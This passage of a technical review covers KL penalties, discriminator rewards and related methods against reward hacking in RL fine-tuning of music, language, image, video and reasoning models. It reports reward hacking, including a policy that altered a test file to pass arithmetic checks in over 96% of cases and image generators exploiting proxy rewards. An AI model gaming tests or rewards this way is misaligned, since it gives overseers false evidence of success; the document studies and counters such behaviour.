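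ReaLchords also needed hand-written rules. Without its penalty for silence, the share of silent accompaniment rose from about 5% to 26.5%, compared with 2.8% in real songs. A policy trained on the KL term alone, without any rules, was silent 33% of the time. Silence is another safe choice when the melody is unknown, because it avoids a wrong guess.

### How weak the KL penalty was

Wu and colleagues report only one KL coefficient, β = 0.001, and no experiments with a stronger penalty. At this value, one point of reward offsets 1,000 nats of KL divergence.

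A policy can collapse onto a common chord with a KL divergence far below 1,000 nats. Suppose a piece has 16 chord changes, and the reference model gives the common chord a probability of one half each time. A policy that always plays this chord has a reverse KL of 16 log 2, or about 11 nats, so with β at 0.001 the penalty is 0.011 points. A discriminator that classifies the result as artificial can lower the reward by up to 0.69 points. For the KL penalty to match that, β would have to be about 0.06, sixty times its current value.

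The 2024 system's KL penalty was probably several times stronger, though the two systems' rewards are not on exactly the same scale. It used a KL coefficient of 0.5 and multiplied the reward by 50, which is equivalent to a β of 0.01. It also had no explicit rule against invalid sequences, which the 2025 system needed. *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords* reports that runs without a KL term produced such sequences, so the KL penalty prevented them in the 2024 system.

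The earlier experiments also give some indication of what a stronger KL penalty would do. The policy trained with only the KL term and rules had harmony of 46.4% and a chord-length entropy of 1.80. Adding the reward models raised harmony to 48.2% and lowered the entropy to 1.35. A stronger penalty should partly reverse these changes, restoring some rhythmic variety while lowering harmony by less than two points. It might not restore as much variety as a discriminator, since even 1.80 is well below the 2.19 of real songs. Quality may also fall, because ten musicians in a listening test preferred the policies trained with reward models to the one trained without them.

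The choice of reference model also matters. Wu and colleagues say that earlier work had failed to train a good accompanist with the usual reference, a copy of the supervised model, but the figures from that work show a less severe problem. With the supervised model as the reference, harmony was 46.1% and chord-length entropy was 1.56, compared with 48.2% and 1.35 for the whole-melody model. The usual reference gave slightly worse harmony and perhaps more variety, though the uncertainty in the entropy is large.

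The existing experiments show that a discriminator helps when the KL penalty is weak. To show that a KL penalty is insufficient, researchers would need to train policies at many values of β and compare their harmony with GAPT's at equal diversity. Caccia and colleagues made a similar comparison between language GANs and a supervised model at many temperatures.

### Discriminator rewards for text since 2023

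Wu and colleagues cite a few papers from 2023 and 2024 that use adversarial training for specific language tasks. Several broader attempts have appeared since 2025. Some train a discriminator against reference text, as GAPT does with chords. Others train a reward model against an adversary that searches for its mistakes, which makes the score harder to exploit but does not keep the policy close to any data.

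The closest counterpart to GAPT is VARL, the method of Damani and colleagues. It multiplies the discriminator's output by the result of an automatic check:

R(x, y) = 1[y passes the check] × D(y)

When the task reward is multiplied by the discriminator's score D, a correct answer earns little if it looks artificial, and a wrong answer earns nothing however natural it looks. An added discriminator reward can change the total by only a limited amount, whereas multiplying by a near-zero D cancels the whole task reward.

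In a test on repairing computer programs, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping its edits about as small as those of human programmers. A model trained on the check alone reached similar accuracy but tended to rewrite the whole program. In story writing, where another language model served as the check, VARL's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. A model trained without the discriminator had a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

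When the discriminator was given the full text of each story, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Damani and colleagues therefore gave the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone instead.

Damani and colleagues also tested several KL coefficients in an arithmetic task where the model could pass by altering the test file. With β at 0, 0.001 and 0.01, the policy cheated in more than 96% of cases. With VARL it cheated in 1%, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to about 60%. They argue that a KL penalty works token by token and so misses properties of the whole answer. A simpler explanation is that the penalty was too small. About 10% of the demonstrations, which came from another AI model, already contained cheating. If the reference model cheated at that rate, a policy that always cheated would have a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats,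 and would lose only 0.023 points at the largest β. An ideal discriminator would give D = 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 0.09, and so remove about nine-tenths of the reward. This comparison supports the discriminator more directly than the music experiments do, but it doesn't test larger KL coefficients.

The discriminator provided the only task reward for Chi and colleagues' student models. GPT-4o scored the 14-billion-parameter student's answers at 52.1 on average, compared with 50.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same teacher's answers and 51.7 for the teacher. In a small simulation where the teacher's distribution had several peaks, the student trained with the discriminator concentrated on the peaks it could reach, while ordinary fine-tuning spread the student over all of them. This suggests that a discriminator reward can reduce variety compared with ordinary fine-tuning, even when it is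 the only reward.

Two other methods compare the policy with human or expert text but keep the judge fixed. *AAPA* (Qian, An and colleagues, 2025) adds a small frozen discriminator, trained on expert answers, to existing preference training. Chi and colleagues' failed run suggests that such a discriminator needs other constraints. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains a model to write as a particular person would. A language model compares the policy's reply with the person's real one and rates from 1 to 7 which seems more human. The reward stops rising at 5, on the view that a reply rated much "more human" than a real one is probably exploiting the judge.

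*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a reward model to find errors that a generator inserts into correct steps of mathematical reasoning. Using the reward model to guide other models' solutions raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on average over the best earlier method, and by 5.3 points on unfamiliar kinds of problem. *RLAC* (2026) trains a critic alongside the policy and reports more factually accurate text and more correct code. Its critics worked better when they kept learning than when they stayed fixed.

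## Image generators: selective KL penalties, adversarial rewards and training on real images

Reward training can cause an image generator to put large, legible captions over blurred backgrounds or fill every scene with garish colour. A KL penalty prevents much of this but slows the rise in reward. Three methods from late 2025 try to avoid that slowdown. GARDO penalises only samples whose scores look suspicious, Adv-GRPO retrains the reward model against reference images, and DDRL replaces the usual penalty with ordinary training on real or reference images.

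### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise added to real images. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise, x_T, and removes a little at each step until it reaches the finished image, x_0. *GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) describes this process in RL terms. The state is the prompt c, the step t and the noisy image x_t. The action is the next, slightly less noisy image, x_(t−1), and the model receives the reward r(x_0, c) only at the end.

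At each step the network computes the mean of a normal distribution, and the sampler draws the next image from it. If the policy and the reference model have means μ_θ and μ_ref and the same variance s², the divergence at that step is

KL = ||μ_θ − μ_ref||² / (2s²)

The penalty for a whole generation is the sum of these terms over all the steps. Many paths can lead to the same image, so the average sum is an upper bound on the divergence between the distributions of finished images.

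Many recent generators are flow models, which predict a velocity v that leads from noise to an image and follow it without any randomness. The same starting noise then always gives the same image, so the model has no alternatives to try and no action probabilities to adjust. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding fresh noise during sampling. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) gives the resulting equation:

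dx_t = [ v + (σ_t² / 2t)(x_t + (1 − t)v) ] dt + σ_t dw, with σ_t = a √(t/(1 − t))

Here t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image), dw is the fresh noise and a sets its strength. The expression x_t + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the noise in x_t. Each step removes slightly more of this estimated noise than it would if no fresh noise were added. The extra removal offsets the fresh noise, so the distribution of images at every stage stays the same.

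Flow-GRPO then samples a group of images for each prompt, often 24, and gives each image an advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes every denoising step more likely if the image's reward is above average and less likely if it is below average. The objective also includes a KL penalty, which, according to *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026), keeps the policy close to the initial model to preserve its general capabilities.

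### What the failures look like

The kind of damage depends on the reward. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained Janus-Pro with several rewards in turn. Janus-Pro generates images token by token rather than by diffusion, but developers of diffusion models use many of the same rewards.

Training with HPS, a reward model trained on human preferences, made the pictures vivid and then unrealistically oversaturated. When the reward came from an object detector, or from a model that checks whether the image matches the prompt, the pictures became plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle. Combining HPS with the object detector helped only partly, and the colours were still too strong.

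Every one of these rewards also led to structural errors, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with a flawed and a sound image for the same prompt, and checked which image each reward model scored higher. Counting a tie as half, HPS was right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. ImageReward, another preference model, did best of the existing models at 68%, while a predictor of aesthetic appeal scored 42%, worse than chance. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Rewards like these therefore often fail to penalise a policy for structural errors.

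Hong and colleagues responded by improving the proxy. They used about 200 images to search automatically for an instruction that made a vision-language model good at spotting artifacts. They then used the model's estimate of whether an image was free of artifacts as an extra reward. This detector was right on 80% of the pairs. Adding it to HPS raised the policy's realism score on the WISE benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Before reward training, the model scored 0.36 for realism, so training on HPS alone had raised that score despite the visible artifacts.

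Rewards for legible text cause a different problem because they ignore the background. A text-recognition program (OCR) reads the image, and the reward depends only on how well the result matches the requested words. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on this reward without a KL penalty. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93 in 600 steps, but the images became noisy and more alike, their backgrounds blurred, and their scores from preference models not used in training fell.

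Part of the damage comes from GRPO dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the images in a group have nearly equal rewards, this turns tiny differences into large advantages. Two images with rewards of 0.900 and 0.901 would get advantages of −1 and 1, the same as if their rewards were 0.2 and 0.8. He and colleagues found that leaving out this division reduced the loss of quality, though the images still scored below the original model's on most of the other measures.

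### GARDO: a penalty for suspicious samples only

A KL penalty normally applies to every sample, including those that deserve their high scores. GARDO instead looks for samples that the proxy reward ranks much higher than other reward models do. For image i in a batch of B images, let w be the fraction of the batch that the image beats under a given reward model:

w(y_i) = (1/B) Σ_(j≠i) 1[y_i > y_j]

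He and colleagues define the image's uncertainty as

U(x_i) = w(proxy score) − average of w(auxiliary scores)

An image that beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy, but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward, has an uncertainty of 0.70, which is 0.95 minus the average of the other two ranks (0.25). Because the calculation uses ranks, the scores don't need to be on a common scale. GARDO then applies the KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of each batch. With β = 0.04, the average weight across the batch is about 0.004, less than half the uniform penalty of 0.01 that the researchers used for comparison.

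Medina and Janet also used uncertainty to protect their molecule generator, but they gave uncertain samples less weight in the update. GARDO keeps the reward of an uncertain sample and adds a penalty that pulls the model towards the reference model.

As a second change, He and colleagues replace the reference model with a copy of the current policy whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after a fixed number of steps. At the KL optimum, two equally good images keep the relative frequencies they had under the reference model. Earlier sections treated this as protection against collapse, but He and colleagues see it as a drawback because a good image that the reference model rarely produces remains rare.

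Such resets weaken the anchor. If each round of training reached its optimum, the first would multiply the original probabilities by exp(r/β), and the second would multiply the result by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds the policy would be

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(k r(y)/β)

Ten rounds at β = 0.04 therefore have the same optimum as one run at β = 0.004. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) identifies the same accumulation in another diffusion method that keeps updating its reference. GARDO's threshold limits how far the policy moves between resets, but not how far it moves in total.

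GARDO's third change encourages variety. It multiplies each positive advantage by the distance between that image and its nearest neighbour in the group, measured using features from the vision model DINOv3. A near-copy of another image therefore gets only a small advantage, even if it scores well. Negative advantages stay unchanged, so the policy isn't rewarded for images that are unusual but bad. ORGAN divided the reward by the number of copies, which penalised only exact repeats.

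### What GARDO achieved

He and colleagues first demonstrated the method on a small diffusion model that generated points from a mixture of normal distributions. Several clusters had high rewards, including a central one that had only a tenth of the others' density under the reference model. Ordinary RL barely increased the reward with a large β, and the policy collapsed with a small one. GARDO reached the highest reward and found all the rewarded clusters. The diversity term alone also found them all. The reward in this demonstration was the actual goal, so the experiment tested exploration and variety but not protection against a faulty proxy.

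The main experiments used two proxy rewards, text accuracy and GenEval. GenEval checks whether an image has the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The table shows scores after 600 steps for text accuracy and 2,000 for GenEval. PickScore and HPSv3 are preference models, and CLIPScore measures agreement between image and prompt.

| Training | Proxy score | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
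|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 27.9 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Text, uniform KL penalty | 0.86 | 22.45 | 28.6 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text, GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GenEval, uniform KL penalty | 0.81 | 22.5 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
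| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The uniform penalty did protect the images. With β = 0.01 and no division by the standard deviation, the preference scores ended slightly above the original model's on both tasks. GARDO was faster than the uniform penalty, matching the proxy score of training without a penalty in the same number of steps. But on GenEval, its image quality as measured by HPSv3 ended below that of both the original model and the model trained with the uniform penalty.

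The diversity term contributed a good deal to GARDO's results. Without it, the selective penalty and the resets left GenEval diversity at 19.98 and HPSv3 at 8.61, both below the original model's scores. However, the diversity measure and the training term both use distances between image features, so the measure is not an independent check. The GARDO paper also reports aesthetic and ImageReward scores as unseen measures, although GARDO uses both models to choose which images to penalise. PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv3 are fairer tests.

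Loosening the KL penalty helped the policy learn a task the original model could hardly do. He et al. trained policies on prompts for one to nine objects, then tested them on prompts for ten. The original model drew the right number 1% of the time, a policy with a uniform β of 0.04 did so 9% of the time, one with no penalty 28%, and one trained with GARDO 38%. With eleven objects, the original model again succeeded 1% of the time, and all the trained policies did worse than with ten. GARDO's success rate fell to 18%.

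GARDO cannot detect an error that the proxy and the auxiliary models share. Its auxiliary models were an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, and tests by Hong and colleagues suggest that both often miss malformed objects. The GARDO paper names the dependence on auxiliary models as the method's main limitation and leaves open whether it would scale to video.

### Adv-GRPO: retraining the reward model against reference images

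Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, noticed that existing reward models gave low scores to many high-quality images. Their method, Adv-GRPO, trains the reward model as a discriminator, with reference images as its examples of real data. They generated eight reference images per prompt with Qwen-Image, another text-to-image model, so the discriminator pushes Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) towards Qwen-Image's pictures rather than photographs.

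They applied the idea in three ways. The first used PickScore as the reward model and trained the generator with GRPO to raise its images' scores. Whenever generated images scored higher on average than the reference images, the researchers took this as a sign of reward hacking and updated the last two layers of PickScore's image network with the usual GAN discriminator loss. Wu and colleagues similarly updated the discriminator only when its reward rose too high.

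A text-recognition program has no trainable scoring network, so the second version left it fixed and used a weighted sum:

R(x) = λ R_text(x) + (1 − λ) × CLIP similarity to a reference image

There is no adversary in this version, although Mao and colleagues present it as part of the same framework.

The third version dropped the existing rewards. It used DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, to extract features of the whole image and of randomly chosen patches. DINOv2 stayed frozen, while a small classifier on top of it learned to separate reference images from generated ones. The reward gave 70% of the weight to the whole image and 30% to the patches, so it could reflect both composition and local texture.

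This classifier received ten updates for every generator update, far more than Wu and colleagues gave their discriminator. This was probably workable because the classifier's hinge loss does not force its score into the range from 0 to 1, and GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so small differences between poor images can still guide the generator.

### The win rates and their baselines

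Twelve expert evaluators compared pairs of images for aesthetics, agreement with the prompt, and quality, meaning sound structure and freedom from distortions. In all they made 12,000 judgements. The two headline figures come from different rewards and different baselines:

| Reward for Adv-GRPO | Compared with | Criterion | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore | Quality | 70.0% |
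| DINO classifier | Original SD3 | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
| DINO classifier | Flow-GRPO trained on DINO similarity | Aesthetics | 75.2% |
| DINO classifier | Flow-GRPO trained on DINO similarity | Quality | 66.3% |
| Text accuracy plus CLIP similarity | Flow-GRPO trained on text accuracy | Aesthetics | 85.3% |

(The paper's introduction attributes the 70.0% to aesthetics, but its abstract and results give it for quality.)

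In the PickScore comparison, the two policies had almost the same proxy score (22.78 for Adv-GRPO and 22.82 for Flow-GRPO, against 21.70 for SD3), so the evaluators' preference doesn't simply reflect less training on the reward. Some of PickScore's bias remained, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that optimising it still tended to reduce image quality.

The comparison with DINO similarity is the best evidence for the trained classifier, because both policies learned from DINO features and reference images but only one had a reward that adapted to its output. The 85.3% win rate does not measure the effect of adversarial training, because it was obtained with a fixed reward.

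Mao and colleagues also tried Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty. PickScore rose only to 21.84 and text accuracy to 0.80, compared with 22.78 and 0.91 for Adv-GRPO. They describe the penalty as hard to tune, because large coefficients block progress and small ones permit reward hacking. He and colleagues reached a text accuracy of 0.86 with a KL penalty and no measured loss of preference scores, so Mao and colleagues' weaker result is probably due partly to their settings.

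### What the reference images determine

The reference images determine what the discriminator rewards. When Mao and colleagues used anime or science-fiction pictures as references, SD3 adopted those styles. This is useful for a designer who wants a particular style, but any bias or flaw common to the reference images also becomes part of the target.

Because it trains on Qwen-Image's pictures, Adv-GRPO also partly copies a different model, as in Chi and colleagues' work on language models. With the DINO reward, SD3's text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69, even though the reward did not measure text. Ordinary supervised training on reference images reached 0.68, so much of the gain seems to come from the pictures, whichever training method is used. The evaluators still preferred Adv-GRPO's images to those from supervised training more than 70% of the time for both quality and aesthetics.

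Using just 200 reference images raised the similarity of the generator's output to them from 0.592 to about 0.62, and using 500 or 1,000 gave about the same result. But similarity to a small set is a poor test of variety, and neither the automatic measures nor the human ratings covered how much images generated from the same prompt differed. The style experiment shows that this kind of anchor can easily produce a uniform look.

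### DDRL: the training loss as an anchor

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, attribute reward hacking to the fact that the usual penalty, the reverse KL, is averaged over the policy's own samples. As the policy drifts, it produces noisy images unlike any the reference model was trained on, and the reference model's predictions for them are unreliable. Because the policy began as a copy of the reference model, the two may make the same bad prediction, in which case the penalty is close to zero.

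They tested this with Cosmos2.5, a family of NVIDIA video models. With β set to 0.1, ten to a hundred times its value in their other runs with the penalty, the KL divergence levelled off midway through training, but the videos still developed noisy textures later.

Their alternative, data-regularised diffusion RL (DDRL), measures the forward KL from the data to the policy. For a diffusion model, this is the ordinary training loss up to weights and a constant. The trainer takes a real video, adds noise ε to obtain x̃_t, and minimises

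||ε_θ(x̃_t, t, c) − ε||²

while RL raises the reward of the policy's own videos. InstructGPT's extra term for pre-training text worked in a similar way, but DDRL does without the reverse KL penalty.

Simply exchanging one KL for the other changes the optimum. Maximising E_π[r] − β KL(p_data||π) gives

π(y) = β p_data(y) / (μ − r(y))

where μ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the three-output example from the first section, with β = 1 and data frequencies of 90%, 9% and 1%, the rare output would rise to about 80% instead of 56%. To recover the usual optimum, Ye and colleagues transform the reward:

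J(π) = E_π[ −exp(−(r − Z)/β) ] − KL(p_data||π), with Z = β log E_data[exp(r/β)]

Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives p_data(y)/π(y) = exp(−(r(y) − Z)/β), and hence

π*(y) = p_data(y) exp((r(y) − Z)/β)

The constant Z makes these probabilities add up to one. The resulting distribution is the closed-form optimum of the KL-penalised objective, with the data distribution in place of the reference model.

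But Ye and colleagues omitted the transformation in the program they ran, to keep its rewards comparable with those of other methods. This weakens the guarantee against exploits that never occur in the data. With the transformation, such an output can only lower the objective, so the optimal policy never produces it. Without it, an exploit that scores Δ more than everything else makes up a share 1 − β/Δ of the output once Δ exceeds β, which is half at Δ = 2β. The theorem alone therefore doesn't explain the experimental results. Another plausible reason for them is that the same network must both denoise real videos and generate new ones, so it can't easily learn strange outputs without getting worse at ordinary ones.

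### A million GPU hours and 9,600 votes

Ye and colleagues trained Cosmos2.5 models with 2 and 14 billion parameters, using about a million GPU hours. More than 15% of the computation went into tuning the baselines, which were Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, a similar method without a KL penalty. The two rewards were VideoAlign, which combined visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the prompt, and the average of five scores from VBench, a set of video-quality measures.

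After 256 training iterations, people preferred the original model's videos to those of both baselines, although the baselines' rewards had risen. The researchers therefore halved the training for their main comparison and used averaged model weights. Fifteen people then made about 9,600 comparisons between two videos, without knowing which method had made each one. The table shows DDRL's winning margin, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

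| Model and reward | Input | Over original model | Over DanceGRPO | Over Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, VideoAlign | Text | 22.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| 2B, VideoAlign | Image | 4.2 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| 2B, VBench | Text | 8.9 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| 2B, VBench | Image | 15.7 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| 14B, VideoAlign | Text | 8.4 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 14B, VideoAlign | Image | 12.5 | 5.9 | 11.6 |
| 14B, VBench | Text | 4.5 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
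| 14B, VBench | Image | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

All 24 margins favour DDRL, but some are small. If the comparisons were split evenly, each margin would rest on about 400 of them, and if half of those were ties, its standard error would be around 3.5 points. Half of the voters had co-written the paper and may have recognised their method's videos despite the blinding.

With the smaller model and text prompts, DanceGRPO earned a higher average VideoAlign reward than DDRL, 0.715 against 0.604, but its videos won fewer votes. Its higher reward came from motion quality, which rose from −0.45 to 0.16, and visual quality, which rose from −0.01 to 0.49, while agreement with the prompt fell from 1.69 to 1.50. DDRL improved all three scores, raising motion quality to −0.19, visual quality to 0.24 and agreement with the prompt to 1.76.

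DDRL also worked without real data. Ye and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on text accuracy, using images generated by the original model as the anchor data. Text accuracy rose from 0.566 to 0.823, slightly below Flow-GRPO's 0.845, and voters preferred DDRL's images to Flow-GRPO's by 22.1 points. Real data cannot explain this advantage, because the anchor's information came entirely from the original model, as it does with an ordinary KL penalty. The likelier cause is that DDRL measures the loss on samples that the policy did not generate, an effect that the video experiments could not separate from the use of real data. The small difference in text accuracy could also have helped.

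A rise in the diffusion loss may also be a sign of reward hacking. Ye and colleagues found that when the loss rose by more than 10%, the model's outputs were mostly hacked. Sharp rises in the reward and sudden falls in its spread were other possible signs, but the researchers had not found a reliable automatic test.

### Different anchors, different costs

The three papers compare their methods with Flow-GRPO but not with one another, and they use different models, judges and amounts of training, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. The methods do differ in what they need and where they are likely to fail.

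| Method | What holds the policy back | Cost | Likely failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARDO | A recent copy of the policy, for about 10% of samples | A reference model and two small reward models | Errors shared by all the reward models; drift across resets |
| Adv-GRPO | A discriminator trained on reference images, or similarity to them | Eight reference images per prompt and, in two versions, discriminator training | Copying the references' flaws or style; exploiting the discriminator |
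| DDRL | The training loss on real or previously generated images | A suitable dataset, but no reference model in memory | Copying flaws in the data; exploits outside the data if the reward is too strong |

DDRL can require the least compute once the data exist. Its reduced form computes the diffusion loss once per generated video instead of at every training step, which halves the number of network evaluations compared with Flow-GRPO. The reward with text prompts was about the same, 0.636 against 0.627, but with image prompts it fell from 0.180 to 0.143.

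### Doing without a KL penalty

*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) restrains the generator by training its denoising steps in stages, without a KL penalty or a discriminator. It trains only 5 of the 20 steps at first, then 10, 15 and finally all 20. Steps not yet trained behave as they did in the original model, so the schedule temporarily keeps the generator close to that model. During training, the method also generates several candidates from the same starting noise, drops the unpromising ones partway through and makes several continuations of the better ones.

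In experiments by Neupane and colleagues, adding a KL penalty made the policy more robust against reward hacking but lowered the reward from 0.3830 to 0.3800 and the diversity score from 1.3035 to 1.3002. The difference was larger on difficult prompts, where 56% of images passed a reward threshold with the penalty and 78% without it.

These figures come from two separate comparisons with different rules for choosing the checkpoint, so the small differences mean little. The reward was CLIPScore, which the researchers say can give a high score to an image of cooked chicken beside a chessboard for the prompt "chicken playing chess", so a higher pass rate could include more such mistakes. Neupane and colleagues report no separate measurement of the added robustness, and their human evaluation did not include the KL version. The experiment supports the view that a KL penalty can restrict learning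 that another method already keeps under control, but does not show that the penalty is useless.

iADD's restraint is expensive. It took 7.43 GPU hours to reach a CLIPScore of 0.388, compared with 2.55 for DDPO, the earlier RL method on which it builds.

Two more papers from autumn 2026 question whether total drift is the right thing to limit. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) considers classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that exaggerates the effect of the prompt on each denoising step. Turning it on raised the Z-Image model's GenEval score from 0.258 to 0.667 without any training. A policy that learns to imitate this effect moves away from the unguided model in a useful direction, but an ordinary KL penalty penalizes this change as much as a harmful one of the same size. The paper proposes a term that preserves the useful part of the change.

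*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) instead adds rewards that depend on a group of images and can therefore favour variety. One version compares the distances among the generated images with their distances to eight samples from the reference model. It slowed each training step by about 9%, while two other versions slowed it by no more than 3%. Two of the three also pull the policy towards the reference model. On text rendering, some runs with these two missed the target score until the developers reduced another training coefficient from 5 to 4.

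## Reasoning models: why outputs lose variety despite a KL penalty

Developers train language models to reason by giving them mathematics or programming problems and rewarding the answers that pass an automatic check. The models become more likely to succeed at the first attempt, but their attempts become more alike. When both models get many attempts at each problem, the trained model sometimes solves fewer problems than the model it started from. A KL penalty does not reliably prevent this. The penalty's coefficient is usually small, and even the best policy under the penalty may favour one kind of answer. Training can also lose answers that the best policy would keep, and some implementations of the penalty give the wrong gradient.

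### Checkable answers and the missing penalty

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a simple program replaces the reward model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version for mathematics. The program extracts the final answer from a box in the policy's solution and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer.

Researchers measure the results with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 5%. Its average pass@1 is 27.5%, and its average pass@32 is about 90%. If training raises the first success rate to 100% and lowers the second to 0%, both averages become 50%, so pass@1 improves while pass@32 falls by about 40 points.

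*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes this pattern as frequent in reasoning models. Dymetman (2026) writes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that pass@k for large k sometimes falls below the base model's.

Many developers train reasoning models without a KL penalty. The best-known recipe is DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO that removes the penalty and skips problems whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. Dymetman reports the usual argument, that the penalty is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. When a program checks the answers, there is no learned reward model to over-optimise, although policies can exploit automatic graders too. Removing the penalty also avoids running a second model on every sample.

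Dropping the KL penalty may change less than it seems, because the coefficients were already tiny. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model, used β = 0.001. At that value, one more correct answer in every hundred offsets 10 nats of divergence.

Recipes published in 2026 differ in how they handle the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues still use DAPO as their main baseline. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites ProRL, which keeps a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference model to the current policy. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps a penalty and updates the reference. Its method scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, but it also changed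 other parts of the algorithm. Like GARDO's resets, these reference updates let the policy drift any distance from the original model.

### What the best policy keeps

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask whether a policy that solved the penalised problem perfectly would be varied at all. They compare two outputs under the closed-form optimum. The normalising constant cancels, which leaves

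log( π*(y_1) / π*(y_2) ) = log( π_ref(y_1) / π_ref(y_2) ) + ( r(y_1) − r(y_2) ) / β

If the two rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and β has no effect on the ratio. Suppose the reference model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time, a common correct solution 9% and a rare correct solution 1%. With rewards of 0, 1 and 1, the optimum is:

| Setting | Wrong answer | Common correct solution | Rare correct solution |
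|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| β = 1 | 76.8% | 20.9% | 2.3% |
| β = 0.3 | 24.3% | 68.1% | 7.6% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.04% | 90.0% | 10.0% |

The ratio between the two correct solutions stays at 9 to 1 throughout. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a flaw, as GARDO's developers did for images. If the ratio had been a million to one, the model would almost never sample the rare solution at any β.

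But keeping the ratio does not explain a fall in pass@k. In the table, the rare solution becomes ten times more likely, and the chance of seeing it in 32 attempts rises from 28% to 97%. With a reward of 0 or 1, the optimum never makes a correct answer to a training problem less likely than under the reference model, so pass@k on those problems cannot fall. Any decline must come from unequal rewards, training that does not reach the optimum, or poor transfer to new problems.

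Unequal rewards can cause a true collapse. If two solutions are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, the factor is about 10^43. A small bonus for brevity or tidy formatting could produce such a gap between two correct solutions.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which solution the trained policy makes more likely. Suppose the common solution is nine times as likely as the rare one under the reference model, but scores 0.9 where the rare one scores 1. After training, the two are equally likely at β = 0.1/log 9, or about 0.046. Above that value the common solution is more likely, and at β = 0.01 the rare one is about 2,400 times as likely. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this rule in a small simulation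 with two groups of good outputs. The formula put the switch from one group to the other at β = 0.132, and the trained policy switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

Juneja and colleagues prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that the optimum gives some probability to every output the reference model can produce. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but both are correct, because an output with a probability of 10^−43 is possible in theory but will almost never appear in samples.

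### Why forward KL does not automatically help

The variety of a flexible model's outputs depends mainly on the target distribution, because the model can match a complicated target by minimising either reverse or forward KL. Reverse KL has a reputation for concentrating on one group of outputs and forward KL for covering them all, but GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this holds when a simple distribution has to approximate a complicated one.

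Penalising forward KL instead of reverse KL gives the same optimum as DDRL's untransformed objective, except that the reference model replaces the data. Each output's probability is β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Outputs with equal rewards have the same denominator, so the correct solutions again keep their 9-to-1 ratio.

When rewards are unequal, forward KL still concentrates the policy, but less sharply than reverse KL does. If the wrong answer earns a reward of 0, the common solution 0.9 and the rare one 1, then under forward KL with β = 0.01 the rare solution makes up about 98% of the output and the other two about 0.9% each. Under reverse KL, the common solution would make up only 0.04%.

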